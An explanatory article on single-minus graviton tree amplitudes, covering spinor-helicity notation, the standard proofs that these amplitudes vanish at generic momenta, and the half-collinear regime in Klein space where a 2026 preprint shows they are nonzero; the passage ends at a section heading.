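# Nonzero single-minus graviton tree amplitudes

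## Gravitons, helicity and scattering amplitudes

A single-minus graviton tree amplitude is the lowest-order amplitude for a process in which one graviton has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Physicists have usually taken such amplitudes to be zero when four or more gravitons take part. Alfredo Guevara (Institute for Advanced Study), Alexandru Lupsasca (OpenAI and Vanderbilt University), David Skinner (Cambridge), Andrew Strominger (Harvard) and Kevin Weil (OpenAI) posted the preprint *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* on 4 March 2026 and revised it on 9 March. They showed that the amplitudes are nonzero when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. The momenta of real gravitons in our spacetime cannot line up like this, but complex momenta can, and so can real momenta in Klein space, a flat spacetime with two time and two space directions.

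Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026). The graviton paper adapts their method. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the textbook argument that these amplitudes are zero holds only for generic momenta, and GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the company's language models, did much of the work of getting from gluons to gravitons.

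### Amplitudes, trees and loops

A scattering amplitude is a complex number that a quantum theory assigns to a given set of incoming and outgoing particles, each with a specified momentum and helicity. The probability of the scattering process is the squared absolute value of the amplitude, multiplied by standard factors for the incoming flux and the available final momenta.

Physicists usually compute amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams. External lines represent incoming and outgoing particles, internal lines represent particles exchanged between them, and vertices represent interactions. Fixed rules turn each diagram into an algebraic expression with a factor for every vertex and a factor, called a propagator, for every internal line. A tree is a diagram without closed loops. Momentum conservation at its vertices fixes the momentum on every internal line, so evaluating it requires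 no integration. Each closed loop in a diagram adds an integral over one undetermined momentum.

Tree diagrams give the leading contribution to graviton scattering because gravity is weak. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, writes the metric of spacetime as the flat metric plus κh, where h is the field of the gravitational wave and κ = √(32πG), with G Newton's constant. A tree diagram with n external gravitons carries a factor of κⁿ⁻², and each loop adds another factor of κ², which is tiny at any ordinary energy. Guevara and colleagues note that the tree diagrams together should reproduce the full nonlinear classical theory. Loops add the quantum corrections. The graviton paper omits the powers of κ because they only set the overall scale.

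Even tree amplitudes are laborious to calculate because the number of diagrams grows so quickly. Using only vertices where three lines meet, there are 3 ways to join four labelled external lines, 105 ways to join six and 2,027,025 ways to join ten, and gravity also has vertices where four or more lines meet. Yet the terms often cancel and leave a very short expression. Much of the modern study of amplitudes consists of finding and explaining these short expressions, and a whole class of amplitudes equal to zero would be the extreme case.

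### Gravitons and the sign of helicity

A graviton is the quantum of a gravitational wave, as a photon is the quantum of light. It is massless and has spin 2. The metric has ten components at each point, but most of them reflect a choice of coordinates or follow from the others through Einstein's equations. Miller eliminates these components explicitly and is left with two fields, one for each kind of graviton. Photons and gluons, which have spin 1, also come in two kinds. *Aspects of self-dual Yang-Mills and self-dual gravity* (2022) describes the two physical polarization states for spin 1 and spin 2.

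The two kinds differ in helicity, the component of a particle's angular momentum along its direction of motion. Helicity is positive if the angular momentum and the motion point the same way, as *A simpler prescription for MHV graviton tree amplitudes in superstring theory* (2013) defines it, and negative if they point in opposite directions. In units of the reduced Planck constant, it equals +1 or −1 for a photon or gluon and +2 or −2 for a graviton. No observer can overtake a massless particle and see it moving backwards, so all observers agree on the sign. The corresponding classical waves are circularly polarized, one kind turning clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

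Everything that follows uses the amplitude theorists' convention of counting all particles as outgoing. A graviton that comes in with momentum p and helicity +2 enters the formulas as one that goes out with momentum −p and helicity −2. Its energy is then negative, which only means that the particle is really incoming. With this convention, momentum conservation takes the symmetrical form p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 0, and a single function describes all processes that differ only in which particles come in.

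The labels can be misleading because they reverse the helicity of incoming gravitons. Suppose gravitons 1 and 2 collide and gravitons 3 and 4 emerge. With the labels (−, +, +, +), graviton 1 comes in with positive helicity and graviton 2 with negative helicity, while both outgoing gravitons have positive helicity, so one graviton has in effect changed the sign of its helicity. With the labels (−, −, +, +), two positive-helicity gravitons come in and two go out. "Single-minus" refers to the labels, and in the graviton paper graviton n has the negative one.

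### Momenta as pairs of spinors

The energy and momentum of a particle form a four-component vector, which one can arrange as a 2×2 matrix with rows (E + p_z, p_x − ip_y) and (p_x + ip_y, E − p_z). The determinant of this matrix is E² − p_x² − p_y² − p_z². That is the square p² of the four-vector, and in units where the speed of light is 1 it equals the particle's mass squared. For a massless particle the determinant vanishes, and a nonzero 2×2 matrix with vanishing determinant is always the product of a column and a row:

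p = λλ̃

The two-component objects λ and λ̃ are the particle's spinors. For a real momentum in ordinary spacetime, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign. In Klein space, the entries of the matrix are four independent real numbers, and λ and λ̃ are real and independent of each other.

Two spinors of the same type have one natural product, called a bracket. If λᵢ = (a, b) and λⱼ = (c, d), the angle bracket is ⟨ij⟩ = bc − ad, and the square bracket [ij] is the same combination of λ̃ᵢ and λ̃ⱼ. Swapping i and j changes the sign of both brackets, so ⟨ii⟩ = [ii] = 0. A bracket of two different particles vanishes exactly when their spinors of that type are proportional.

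Almost every quantity in the subject reduces to these brackets. The square of the sum of two massless momenta is the determinant of λᵢλ̃ᵢ + λⱼλ̃ⱼ, and multiplying it out gives

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]

For a larger group of particles, the square of the total momentum is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs in the group. When gravitons i and j meet at a vertex, the internal line that leaves it carries momentum pᵢ + pⱼ, so ⟨ij⟩[ij] determines the size of its propagator. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, the two brackets are complex conjugates up to sign and vanish together, but in Klein space or with complex momenta, one can vanish without the other.

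The spinors of a given momentum are not unique. Multiplying λ by a number t and dividing λ̃ by t leaves p unchanged, so Guevara and colleagues use the freedom to fix a convenient form,

λᵢ = (1, zᵢ),  λ̃ᵢ = ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ)

with zᵢ and z̃ᵢ real and independent in Klein space. The brackets become ⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ and [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ). The numbers zᵢ and z̃ᵢ fix the direction of the momentum and ωᵢ its overall size and sign.

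How an amplitude changes under the same rescaling depends on the helicities of the particles. Rescaling the spinors of a positive-helicity graviton multiplies the amplitude by t⁻⁴, and rescaling those of a negative-helicity graviton multiplies it by t⁴. For gluons, the factors are t⁻² and t². A proposed formula with the wrong powers must be wrong, so checking them is an easy way to catch errors.

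Momentum conservation is now the four equations λ₁λ̃₁ + … + λₙλ̃ₙ = 0. Taking the bracket of every λᵢ with a fixed spinor r gives a condition on the λ̃ᵢ, ⟨r1⟩λ̃₁ + … + ⟨rn⟩λ̃ₙ = 0.

For three massless particles, p₁ + p₂ = −p₃ and p₃² = 0, so ⟨12⟩[12] must vanish, as must ⟨13⟩[13] and ⟨23⟩[23]. Miller concludes that either all three λ or all three λ̃ are proportional to each other. Three massless particles therefore have no generic configuration, and statements about generic momenta apply only to four or more.

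### Polarization and the reference spinor

A diagram also needs a factor for each external particle that encodes its helicity. For a gluon, this factor is a polarization vector, which has four components and is orthogonal to the momentum. A gluon has only two physical states, so four components are more than necessary. Part of the excess is gauge invariance, the freedom to add any multiple of the momentum to the polarization vector without changing the amplitude. *Spin Hall effect and Berry curvature of gravitons from quantum field theory* (2026) points out that spinors remove the two unphysical components in a natural way.

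In spinor form, with λₖ written as |k⟩ or ⟨k| and λ̃ₖ as |k], Guevara and colleagues use the polarization vectors

ε⁺ₖ = √2 |k]⟨r| / ⟨rk⟩,  ε⁻ₖ = √2 |r]⟨k| / [rk]

Each numerator is a 2×2 matrix, built like a momentum but with one of the particle's own spinors replaced by a reference spinor, |r⟩ or |r]. Two choices of |r⟩ give polarization vectors that differ by a multiple of the momentum |k]⟨k|, so gauge invariance removes the difference. Each particle can have a different reference spinor, and all of them drop out of the final amplitude, as *The Duality Between Color and Kinematics and its Applications* (2019) explains.

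The only restriction on the reference spinor |r⟩ is that it must not be proportional to the spinor of particle k, because the denominator of ε⁺ₖ is ⟨rk⟩. This condition is easy to satisfy at generic momenta, and physicists choose reference spinors that make as many terms as possible vanish. The traditional argument that single-minus amplitudes are zero relies on such a choice.

A graviton needs a polarization tensor, with two vector indices where a gluon has one. It is the product of two gluon polarization vectors for the same momentum:

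ε⁺⁺ₖ = ε⁺ₖ ε⁺ₖ,  ε⁻⁻ₖ = ε⁻ₖ ε⁻ₖ

The helicities of the two vectors add, 1 + 1 = 2. The mixed product ε⁺ε⁻ has total helicity zero and does not describe a graviton. The fourth powers of t above arise because the tensor contains two polarization vectors, each contributing two powers. The graviton's polarization tensor is thus the square of a gluon's polarization vector, and the relation between gravitons and gluons extends to amplitudes. *The Duality Between Color and Kinematics and its Applications* describes the double copy, a systematic procedure for building gravitational amplitudes from gluon amplitudes.

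### Delta functions and the iε term

Every amplitude contains a delta function that enforces momentum conservation. One can picture δ(x) as the limit of a peak at x = 0 that gets narrower and taller while its area stays fixed. It is zero everywhere else, so when δ(x) multiplies a function inside an integral, only the function's value at x = 0 contributes. Most textbooks set the area to 1, but the gluon and graviton papers both set it to 2π, which absorbs many factors of 2π.

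A delta function is a distribution, or generalised function, which has definite integrals but not an ordinary value at every point. Every amplitude contains the factor δ⁴(p₁ + … + pₙ), a product of one delta function for each component of the total momentum. This factor vanishes unless the total momentum is zero. Physicists commonly leave it out and write the rest of the amplitude as an ordinary function of momenta that add up to zero.

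A less obvious source of delta functions is the propagator. An internal line with momentum P contributes a factor

1/(P² + iε)

where ε, without a plus or minus sign attached, is a small positive number that goes to zero at the end of the calculation. If P² is not zero, the limit is simply 1/P². At P² = 0 the fraction 1/P² is infinite, and an integral that runs across this point has no definite value until somebody says how to treat it. The iε term supplies the rule. In ordinary spacetime this choice ensures that positive-energy waves travel forward in time.

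Writing x for P² and separating real and imaginary parts shows what the rule adds:

1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²)

As ε shrinks, the first term approaches 1/x, with the region around zero cut out symmetrically. The fraction ε/(x² + ε²) in the second term is a peak of height 1/ε and width of order ε. Its area is π for every ε, so it approaches a delta function. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, state the result, the Plemelj formula, for a delta function of area 1, where the extra term is −iπδ(x). For a delta function of area 2π, it is −(i/2)δ(x). Reversing the sign of ε reverses the sign of this term, so the two versions of the propagator differ by −iδ(x).

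The extra term can be ignored for most purposes. Momenta are generic when none of the brackets, and none of the squared momenta P² on internal lines, is zero. For generic momenta the delta functions vanish, one can drop the iε, and a tree amplitude is an ordinary ratio of brackets. Nearly all published formulas for tree amplitudes have this form.

### Amplitudes by number of negative helicities

Amplitudes behave very differently depending on how many of their helicity labels are negative. The table follows Miller's classification for pure gravity with four or more gravitons at generic momenta.

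| Negative helicities | Class | Tree diagrams in lightcone gauge | Tree amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All-plus | None exist | Zero |
| One | Single-minus | Exist, but add up to zero | Zero |
| Two | MHV | Exist | Nonzero |

Reversing every helicity exchanges angle and square brackets, so the all-minus, single-plus and two-plus classes are mirror images of these.

Counting minus legs shows that all-plus tree amplitudes vanish for any momenta. In lightcone gauge, a choice of coordinates that keeps only the two physical fields, every propagator joins a plus end to a minus end, and every vertex has at least one minus leg. A diagram with one vertex therefore has at least one external minus leg. Attaching another vertex uses up one plus leg and one minus leg, but the new vertex brings at least one minus leg, so the number of external minus legs cannot fall.

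The single-minus zero is weaker because diagrams exist and have to cancel. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) draws the same distinction for gluons, with all-plus tree amplitudes vanishing for all allowed momenta and single-minus ones for generic momenta. Older statements often omit this qualification. For instance, *$n$-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (2015) treats both classes as zero at tree level and studies the one-loop contributions, which are nonzero ratios of brackets without the logarithms that loop integrals usually produce. *Two-Loop $n$-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* (2026) adds that supersymmetry, a symmetry between particles of different spin, would force amplitudes of these helicity types to vanish at every order.

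Three gravitons again stand apart. Their single-minus amplitude is nonzero when the three λ are proportional, and with graviton 3 negative it equals, up to a constant,

[12]⁶ / ([13]²[23]²)

Rescaling the spinors of graviton 3 multiplies the amplitude by t⁴, and rescaling those of graviton 1 or 2 multiplies it by t⁻⁴, as the helicities require. Physicists knew this amplitude long before 2026 as the basic building block of gravitational tree amplitudes, but regarded it as a peculiarity of three-particle kinematics.

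Tree amplitudes with two negative helicities are nonzero at generic momenta, while those with fewer vanish. They are called maximally helicity violating (MHV) because of the change in helicity between the incoming and outgoing particles. If two negative-helicity gravitons collide, both are labelled plus in the all-outgoing convention, so an MHV amplitude describes the production of two negative-helicity gravitons and n − 4 positive-helicity ones. With fewer negative-helicity products, the amplitude would be single-minus or all-plus, so this is the largest change of helicity that tree diagrams allow at generic momenta.

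The best-known MHV formula concerns gluons. Parke and Taylor found in 1986 that the tree amplitude for n gluons in a fixed colour order, with gluons a and b negative, is

i ⟨ab⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩…⟨n1⟩) × δ⁴(p₁ + … + pₙ)

A direct calculation would involve on the order of n! terms, as Guevara and colleagues remark, and the answer is a single one. Gravity is more complicated, since gravitons have no colour order and their MHV amplitudes contain square brackets as well. For four gravitons, with 3 and 4 negative, the amplitude is

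i ⟨34⟩⁶[12] / (⟨12⟩⟨13⟩⟨14⟩⟨23⟩⟨24⟩) × δ⁴(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

For larger n, Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen found a closed form in which each term corresponds to a tree graph whose vertices are the positive-helicity gravitons. The sum over these graphs equals the sum over Feynman diagrams, but the individual terms do not match.

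## Why single-minus tree amplitudes were taken to be zero

Textbooks usually prove that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish by counting polarization vectors. Another proof sums diagrams with a leg off-shell, and a third uses supersymmetry. All three are correct for four or more gravitons with generic momenta, and all involve dividing by an angle bracket.

### Counting polarization vectors

An amplitude is a number, so every vector in a Feynman diagram must be paired with another in a dot product. These vectors are either polarization vectors from the external particles or momenta from the vertices. A graviton's polarization tensor is a product of two polarization vectors, so n gravitons contribute 2n polarization vectors. According to the proof, every term contains a dot product of two polarization vectors, and one can choose the reference spinors to make all such products vanish.

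The rule 2pᵢ·pⱼ = ⟨ij⟩[ij] for momenta also works for polarization vectors, because each of them is likewise a product of two spinors. For two positive-helicity gravitons i and j with reference spinors rᵢ and rⱼ, it gives

εᵢ⁺·εⱼ⁺ = ⟨rᵢrⱼ⟩[ij] / (⟨rᵢi⟩⟨rⱼj⟩)

If all the positive-helicity gravitons share one reference spinor r, the numerator contains ⟨rr⟩ = 0, and their polarization vectors are all orthogonal to each other. That leaves products with the negative-helicity graviton n. Writing r̃ for its own reference spinor,

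εₙ⁻·εₖ⁺ = ⟨nr⟩[r̃k] / ([r̃n]⟨rk⟩)

Setting r = λₙ gives ⟨nr⟩ = ⟨nn⟩ = 0. The two vectors in each polarization tensor are orthogonal for any choice of reference spinors, since [kk] = 0 and ⟨nn⟩ = 0. So when r = λₙ, the dot product of any two of the 2n polarization vectors is zero.

The textbook *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) makes this choice for gravitons and then counts momenta. Every term in Einstein's action contains exactly two derivatives, however many powers of the graviton field it has, and each derivative becomes a momentum in a diagram. Every vertex therefore contributes two momenta. A tree with n external legs has the most vertices when three lines meet at each, and it then has n − 2 of them. So there are at most 2(n − 2) momenta in a numerator. (The textbook prints 2(n − 1), which looks like a slip. The proof works with either number.)

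These momenta can pair with at most 2n − 4 of the 2n polarization vectors. At least four are left over and can only pair with each other, so every term contains at least two factors that are zero.

The count for gluons is similar but a little tighter. As *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) explains, the three-gluon vertex is linear in the momenta and the four-gluon vertex contains none, so an n-gluon tree diagram has at most n − 2 momenta for its n polarization vectors.

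| | Gluons | Gravitons |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization vectors | n | 2n |
| Momenta in the numerator, at most | n − 2 | 2(n − 2) |
| Polarization vectors left over, at least | 2 | 4 |
| Products ε·ε in every term, at least | 1 | 2 |

The same count shows why MHV amplitudes can be nonzero. Suppose gravitons a and b both have negative helicity. If we set r = λₐ and give a and b a common reference spinor r̃, every product of polarization vectors vanishes except those between b and the positive-helicity gravitons. Graviton b has only two polarization vectors, so a term can contain at most two such products, which use four vectors. The other 2n − 4 vectors need 2n − 4 momenta, which is exactly the number available.

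The count requires that propagators add no momenta to the numerator. *Covariant representation theory of the Poincaré algebra and some of its extensions* (2009) points out that this is true of gluon propagators in Feynman–'t Hooft gauge, which is enough because amplitudes do not depend on the gauge. The same paper extends the vanishing of gluon amplitudes to gravity using the Kawai–Lewellen–Tye relations, which write each graviton tree amplitude as a sum of products of two gluon tree amplitudes. For a single-minus graviton amplitude, both gluon amplitudes in each product are single-minus, so the sum is zero.

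The other feature is that Einstein gravity has only two derivatives per vertex. *Two-Loop $n$-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* limits the result to Einstein gravity for this reason. A term in the action cubic in the curvature adds vertices with six derivatives. A tree with one such vertex and n − 3 ordinary ones has up to 6 + 2(n − 3) = 2n momenta, enough to pair with every polarization vector, and even all-plus tree amplitudes become nonzero.

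The argument also holds when gravitons are described by a connection instead of the metric, as in *Pure connection formalism for gravity* (2012). There, each external graviton of the majority helicity can contribute three copies of its reference spinor. Setting all the reference spinors equal to the spinor of the one graviton with the opposite helicity gives 3n copies of that spinor, but the n − 2 vertices contain at most 3(n − 2) derivatives to pair with them. Some copies must therefore pair with each other, which makes the amplitude zero.

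### Leaving one graviton off-shell

Miller reviews a proof that sums the diagrams without choosing r = λₙ. The proof uses lightcone gauge, where the only vertex with a single minus leg joins that leg to two plus legs. Any other vertex would add an external minus leg, so single-minus trees contain only the plus-plus-minus vertex. The theory with only this vertex is called self-dual gravity, and it has the same single-minus tree amplitudes as Einstein gravity.

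Now let graviton n go off-shell, so that its momentum p = −(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁) no longer satisfies p² = 0. The off-shell current J(1, …, n−1) is the sum of all tree diagrams that join this leg to the positive-helicity gravitons, including a propagator 1/p² for the leg. To recover the amplitude, one multiplies by p² to remove that propagator, supplies the external factor for graviton n, and lets p² go to zero. Up to a constant,

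𝓜ₙ = ⟨αn⟩⁴ p² J(1, …, n−1) as p² → 0

where α is the fixed reference spinor that defines the lightcone gauge.

The limit is nonzero only if J contains a factor 1/p² that cancels the p² in front. In a typical theory, such as a scalar field with a cubic interaction, J contains this factor, and its coefficient is the amplitude. Each gravity diagram also contains 1/p², along with a pole for every internal line. But when Miller adds the diagrams with the Berends–Giele recursion, a rule that builds larger currents from smaller ones, all the poles in the squared total momentum of three or more gravitons cancel. The only remaining poles that depend on the relation between gravitons are in the angle brackets ⟨ij⟩. For generic momenta, J is therefore finite at p² = 0, and p²J vanishes.

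### The cancellation for four gravitons

The cancellation can be seen with four gravitons, where 1, 2 and 3 have positive helicity and 4 has negative helicity. In the three diagrams, the pair that meets at the first vertex is 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. An internal line connects this vertex to a second one, where the other two gravitons meet.

Up to constants, the rules are as follows. A positive-helicity graviton i contributes ⟨αi⟩⁻⁴, and the negative-helicity one ⟨α4⟩⁴. An internal line contributes one over its squared momentum. The vertex where gravitons 1 and 2 meet contributes (⟨α1⟩⟨α2⟩[12])², and the vertex where their line meets graviton 3 contributes

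(⟨α1⟩⟨α3⟩[13] + ⟨α2⟩⟨α3⟩[23])²

Momentum conservation, in the form ⟨α1⟩λ̃₁ + … + ⟨α4⟩λ̃₄ = 0, simplifies this to (⟨α3⟩⟨α4⟩[34])². Multiplying everything together gives the first diagram,

N [12]²[34]² / (⟨12⟩[12]),  with N = ⟨α4⟩⁶ / (⟨α1⟩⟨α2⟩⟨α3⟩)²

The other two follow by exchanging labels, and N is the same in all of them.

The next step uses the ratio

T = [12][34] / (⟨12⟩⟨34⟩)

which, for four momenta that add up to zero, does not change under any permutation of the labels. Write sᵢⱼ for (pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]. Since p₁ + p₂ = −(p₃ + p₄), s₃₄ equals s₁₂, and so [12]²[34]² = T s₁₂s₃₄ = T s₁₂². The first diagram is then N T s₁₂, and the three together are

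N T (s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₁₃) = N T (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)² = N T p₄² = 0

The factor p² from the general proof has reappeared, and it vanishes because graviton 4 is massless.

This is easy to check numerically. In Klein space, take λᵢ = (1, zᵢ) with z = 0, 1, 2, 3 for gravitons 1 to 4, and λ̃₁ = (3, 2), λ̃₂ = (−5, −3), λ̃₃ = (1, 0) and λ̃₄ = (1, 1). These momenta sum to zero. With α = (0, 1), every ⟨αi⟩ equals 1, so N = 1, and T = 1 as well. The diagrams equal s₁₂ = 1, s₂₃ = 3 and s₁₃ = −4, which sum to zero.

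Each diagram here is nonzero, but their sum vanishes. Choosing α = λ₄ instead makes N zero, so each diagram vanishes separately. The counting argument uses this same choice of reference spinor, so the two proofs are closely related. The off-shell current shows that the terms also cancel for other choices.

### Supersymmetry

In 1977 Grisaru and Pendleton derived the same zeros without diagrams. Supersymmetric gravity has a partner for the graviton, the gravitino, which is a fermion of spin 3/2. A supersymmetry transformation exchanges the two, and the symmetry implies linear relations, called Ward identities, between amplitudes with different particles. One of these identities reads, up to a sign,

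⟨η1⟩ 𝓜(n gravitons) = ⟨ηn⟩ 𝓜(gravitinos 1 and n, gravitons 2 to n−1)

On both sides, particle n has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. The arbitrary spinor η specifies the transformation. The transformation also produces amplitudes with two positive-helicity gravitinos, but these vanish because the two ends of a gravitino line have opposite helicities when all particles are treated as outgoing.

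Setting η = λₙ makes the right-hand side zero and leaves ⟨n1⟩𝓜 = 0. If ⟨n1⟩ is not zero, the single-minus amplitude must be.

Einstein gravity has no gravitinos, but the result still applies to its trees because adding gravitinos would not change the graviton trees. Bern, Dixon and colleagues explain in *One-Loop n-Point Helicity Amplitudes in (Self-Dual) Gravity* that fermionic partners never contribute to tree diagrams whose external particles are all bosons. A fermion line must either run to an external fermion or form a closed loop, and a tree with only external gravitons allows neither.

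### Why three gravitons always escaped

The three-graviton amplitude is an exception, even though its single vertex also supplies too few momenta, two for six polarization vectors. In the special three-particle kinematics where the three λ are proportional, ⟨31⟩ and ⟨32⟩ vanish. Setting r = λ₃ would then put a zero in the denominators of ε₁⁺ and ε₂⁺, so the counting argument cannot be applied.

The off-shell current shows where the nonzero value comes from. For two positive-helicity gravitons, Miller's formula gives, up to a constant,

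J(1, 2) = [12] / (⟨12⟩⟨α1⟩²⟨α2⟩²)

With only two gravitons on this side, p² is simply ⟨12⟩[12]. The zero in p² and the pole in J are the same bracket, and they cancel:

𝓜₃ = ⟨α3⟩⁴[12]² / (⟨α1⟩²⟨α2⟩²)

Momentum conservation gives ⟨α3⟩/⟨α2⟩ = −[12]/[13] and ⟨α3⟩/⟨α1⟩ = [12]/[23]. Substituting these removes α and leaves [12]⁶/([13]²[23]²), the standard three-graviton amplitude.

For four or more gravitons with generic momenta, p² can go to zero while every ⟨ij⟩ stays nonzero, so this cancellation does not occur. Brandhuber and colleagues nevertheless treat the corresponding three-gluon amplitude as the first member of an infinite family, and Miller makes the same connection for gravity. Guevara and colleagues note in their gluon paper that the single-minus three-gluon amplitude was already known to contain the factor δ(⟨12⟩)δ(⟨13⟩), which restricts it to momenta with proportional λ.

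### Why one-loop amplitudes are nonzero

For generic momenta, single-minus amplitudes vanish at tree level but are nonzero at one loop. These results are consistent because the one-loop contributions carry an extra factor of κ², so the tree term can vanish even when the one-loop term does not. The four-graviton process with labels (−, +, +, +) is therefore purely a quantum effect for such momenta.

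The polarization count no longer shows that the amplitude vanishes once there is a loop. A one-loop diagram with n external legs and only cubic vertices has n vertices, two more than a tree. Its numerator can contain 2n momenta, one for each polarization vector.

Supersymmetry also stops being useful for pure gravity at loop level, because gravitinos can circulate in a closed loop. In supergravity, their contribution cancels that of the gravitons, and the Ward identity still holds. Pure gravity has no gravitinos to cancel the graviton loop. *Two-Loop $n$-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* adds that at one loop, even without supersymmetry, equal numbers of massless bosonic and fermionic states, minimally coupled to gravity, are enough to make both the all-plus and the single-minus amplitudes vanish in four dimensions.

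The tree-level zeros still simplify the one-loop result. Logarithms in a loop amplitude come from configurations where two lines in the loop go on-shell, and one can then cut the loop into two tree amplitudes. Each cut line has a plus end and a minus end, so with the external negative-helicity graviton, the two trees have three minus labels between them. At least one tree therefore has no more than one minus label and vanishes, so the one-loop single-minus amplitudes contain no logarithms, as Miller explains.

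One-loop single-minus graviton amplitudes are difficult to compute. Physicists had explicit results for four, five and six gravitons before *$n$-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* gave a recursive expression for any number. Ordinary recursion was not enough because the amplitudes have double poles in the squared total momentum of two positive-helicity gravitons. The usual factorization into smaller amplitudes does not determine the single pole that accompanies each double pole.

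### The condition on the reference spinor

The weak step in the counting argument is choosing r = λₙ, which turns the denominator ⟨rk⟩ of each positive-helicity polarization vector into ⟨nk⟩. This choice is valid only if ⟨nk⟩ is nonzero for every positive-helicity graviton k.

This condition is easy to overlook. For all-plus amplitudes, *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* requires the reference momentum to differ from the momentum of every graviton. This is always possible, because there are infinitely many directions and only n to avoid. For single-minus amplitudes, the textbook sets the reference momenta of all the positive-helicity gravitons equal to the momentum of the negative-helicity one, without requiring that momentum to differ from theirs. No other direction can be used in this case, since only λₙ makes all the polarization vectors orthogonal.

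The other proofs need similar conditions. The supersymmetry argument divides by ⟨n1⟩, and the off-shell current is finite only if the brackets ⟨ij⟩ in its denominators are nonzero. The ratio T in the four-graviton calculation has ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ in its denominator.

Some research papers do state the restriction. *Two-Loop $n$-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* presents these proofs as valid for generic kinematics, and the gluon paper uses the same qualification. Brandhuber and colleagues also point out that the old statement for gluons remains literally true in one sense, because the amplitude is zero if one drops the iε term and treats it as a meromorphic function of complex momenta (smooth except at poles). The proofs do not cover the case in Klein space where ⟨nk⟩ = 0 and the iε term remains, which is where Guevara and colleagues found the nonzero graviton amplitudes.

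## The half-collinear regime

A set of massless momenta is half-collinear if

⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair i, j

while the square brackets [ij] can take any values that momentum conservation allows. Guevara and colleagues introduced the term in their gluon paper. Only the λ spinors have to be parallel. Brandhuber and colleagues write the condition as λᵢ = cᵢλ, with one common spinor λ and a number cᵢ for each particle. It is enough to require ⟨in⟩ = 0 for the n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons, because spinors proportional to λₙ are also proportional to each other.

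The momenta are then pᵢ = λ(cᵢλ̃ᵢ). Any sum of these momenta is λ times a sum of λ̃ spinors, so it is also massless. Therefore P² = 0 on every internal line of every tree diagram, and all the propagators are singular.

### Why it needs Klein space or complex momenta

In ordinary spacetime, only parallel momenta satisfy the condition. There, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ up to a sign, so ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] vanish together. Witten's *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* identifies this sign as the sign of the energy. *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013) gives the size of both brackets as the square root of (pᵢ + pⱼ)². For two outgoing gravitons with energies Eᵢ and Eⱼ and an angle θ between them, (pᵢ + pⱼ)² = 2EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θ), which vanishes only at θ = 0.

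Turning one space direction into a second time direction removes the obstacle. Replace p_y by iq, with q real, in the matrix that represents a momentum. Its rows become (E + p_z, p_x + q) and (p_x − q, E − p_z). All four entries are now real and independent, and the determinant is

p² = E² + q² − p_x² − p_z²

with two plus signs and two minus signs. This is Klein space, which Atanasov, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus*, name after the mathematician Felix Klein. Its spinors λ and λ̃ are therefore real and independent.

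For example, if λ = (1, 0), the bottom row of the matrix is zero and the top row can be anything, so E = p_z and p_x = q. These momenta form a plane in which every vector is massless and any two vectors are orthogonal. The light cone of ordinary spacetime contains straight lines but no such plane.

Up to an overall sign, the Lorentz group of Klein space consists of two copies of SL(2,ℝ), the group of real 2×2 matrices with determinant 1. One copy acts only on λ and the other only on λ̃. A change of frame therefore never mixes angle brackets with square brackets, and momenta that are half-collinear in one frame are half-collinear in all of them.

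Physicists use Klein space as a calculational tool, not as a model of the spacetime we live in, much as they use Euclidean space, where all four directions are spatial. According to Atanasov and colleagues, its advantages over Euclidean space include that particles can be on-shell and that three massless particles can scatter without all being parallel. The half-collinear regime for n = 3 is the three-particle configuration with all angle brackets zero, and *From Feynman diagrams to the amplituhedron* (2024) finds that the only nonzero gluon amplitudes there are single-minus.

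Complex momenta also have independent λ and λ̃, so they can be half-collinear. Guevara and colleagues expect single-minus amplitudes to exist for such momenta as well, but Brandhuber and colleagues dispute this.

### The polarization count without r = λₙ

The counting proof fails in the half-collinear regime because its reference spinor, r = λₙ, makes every positive-helicity polarization vector singular, as Guevara and colleagues point out. Any spinor that is not a multiple of λ is still allowed. With such a choice, the polarization vectors of the positive-helicity gravitons remain orthogonal to each other, but their products with the vector of graviton n are

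εₙ⁻·εₖ⁺ = −(cₙ/cₖ) [r̃k] / [r̃n]

These products no longer depend on the spinor r, so changing r cannot make them vanish. Setting the other reference spinor, r̃, equal to λ̃ₖ removes the product for one graviton k, but removing all of them this way would require all the positive-helicity λ̃ₖ to be parallel.

Counting the momenta again shows that a nonzero term is possible. The product of εₙ⁻ with any momentum pⱼ is proportional to ⟨nj⟩, which is zero, so both polarization vectors of graviton n must contract with those of positive-helicity gravitons. This leaves 2n − 4 polarization vectors, and the vertices supply up to 2(n − 2) momenta, exactly enough to contract with them. The same count allows MHV amplitudes to be nonzero at generic momenta.

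The diagrams' numerators can thus be nonzero while their denominators vanish. Miller notes the same loophole in the proof that uses off-shell currents.

### Why every angle bracket has to vanish

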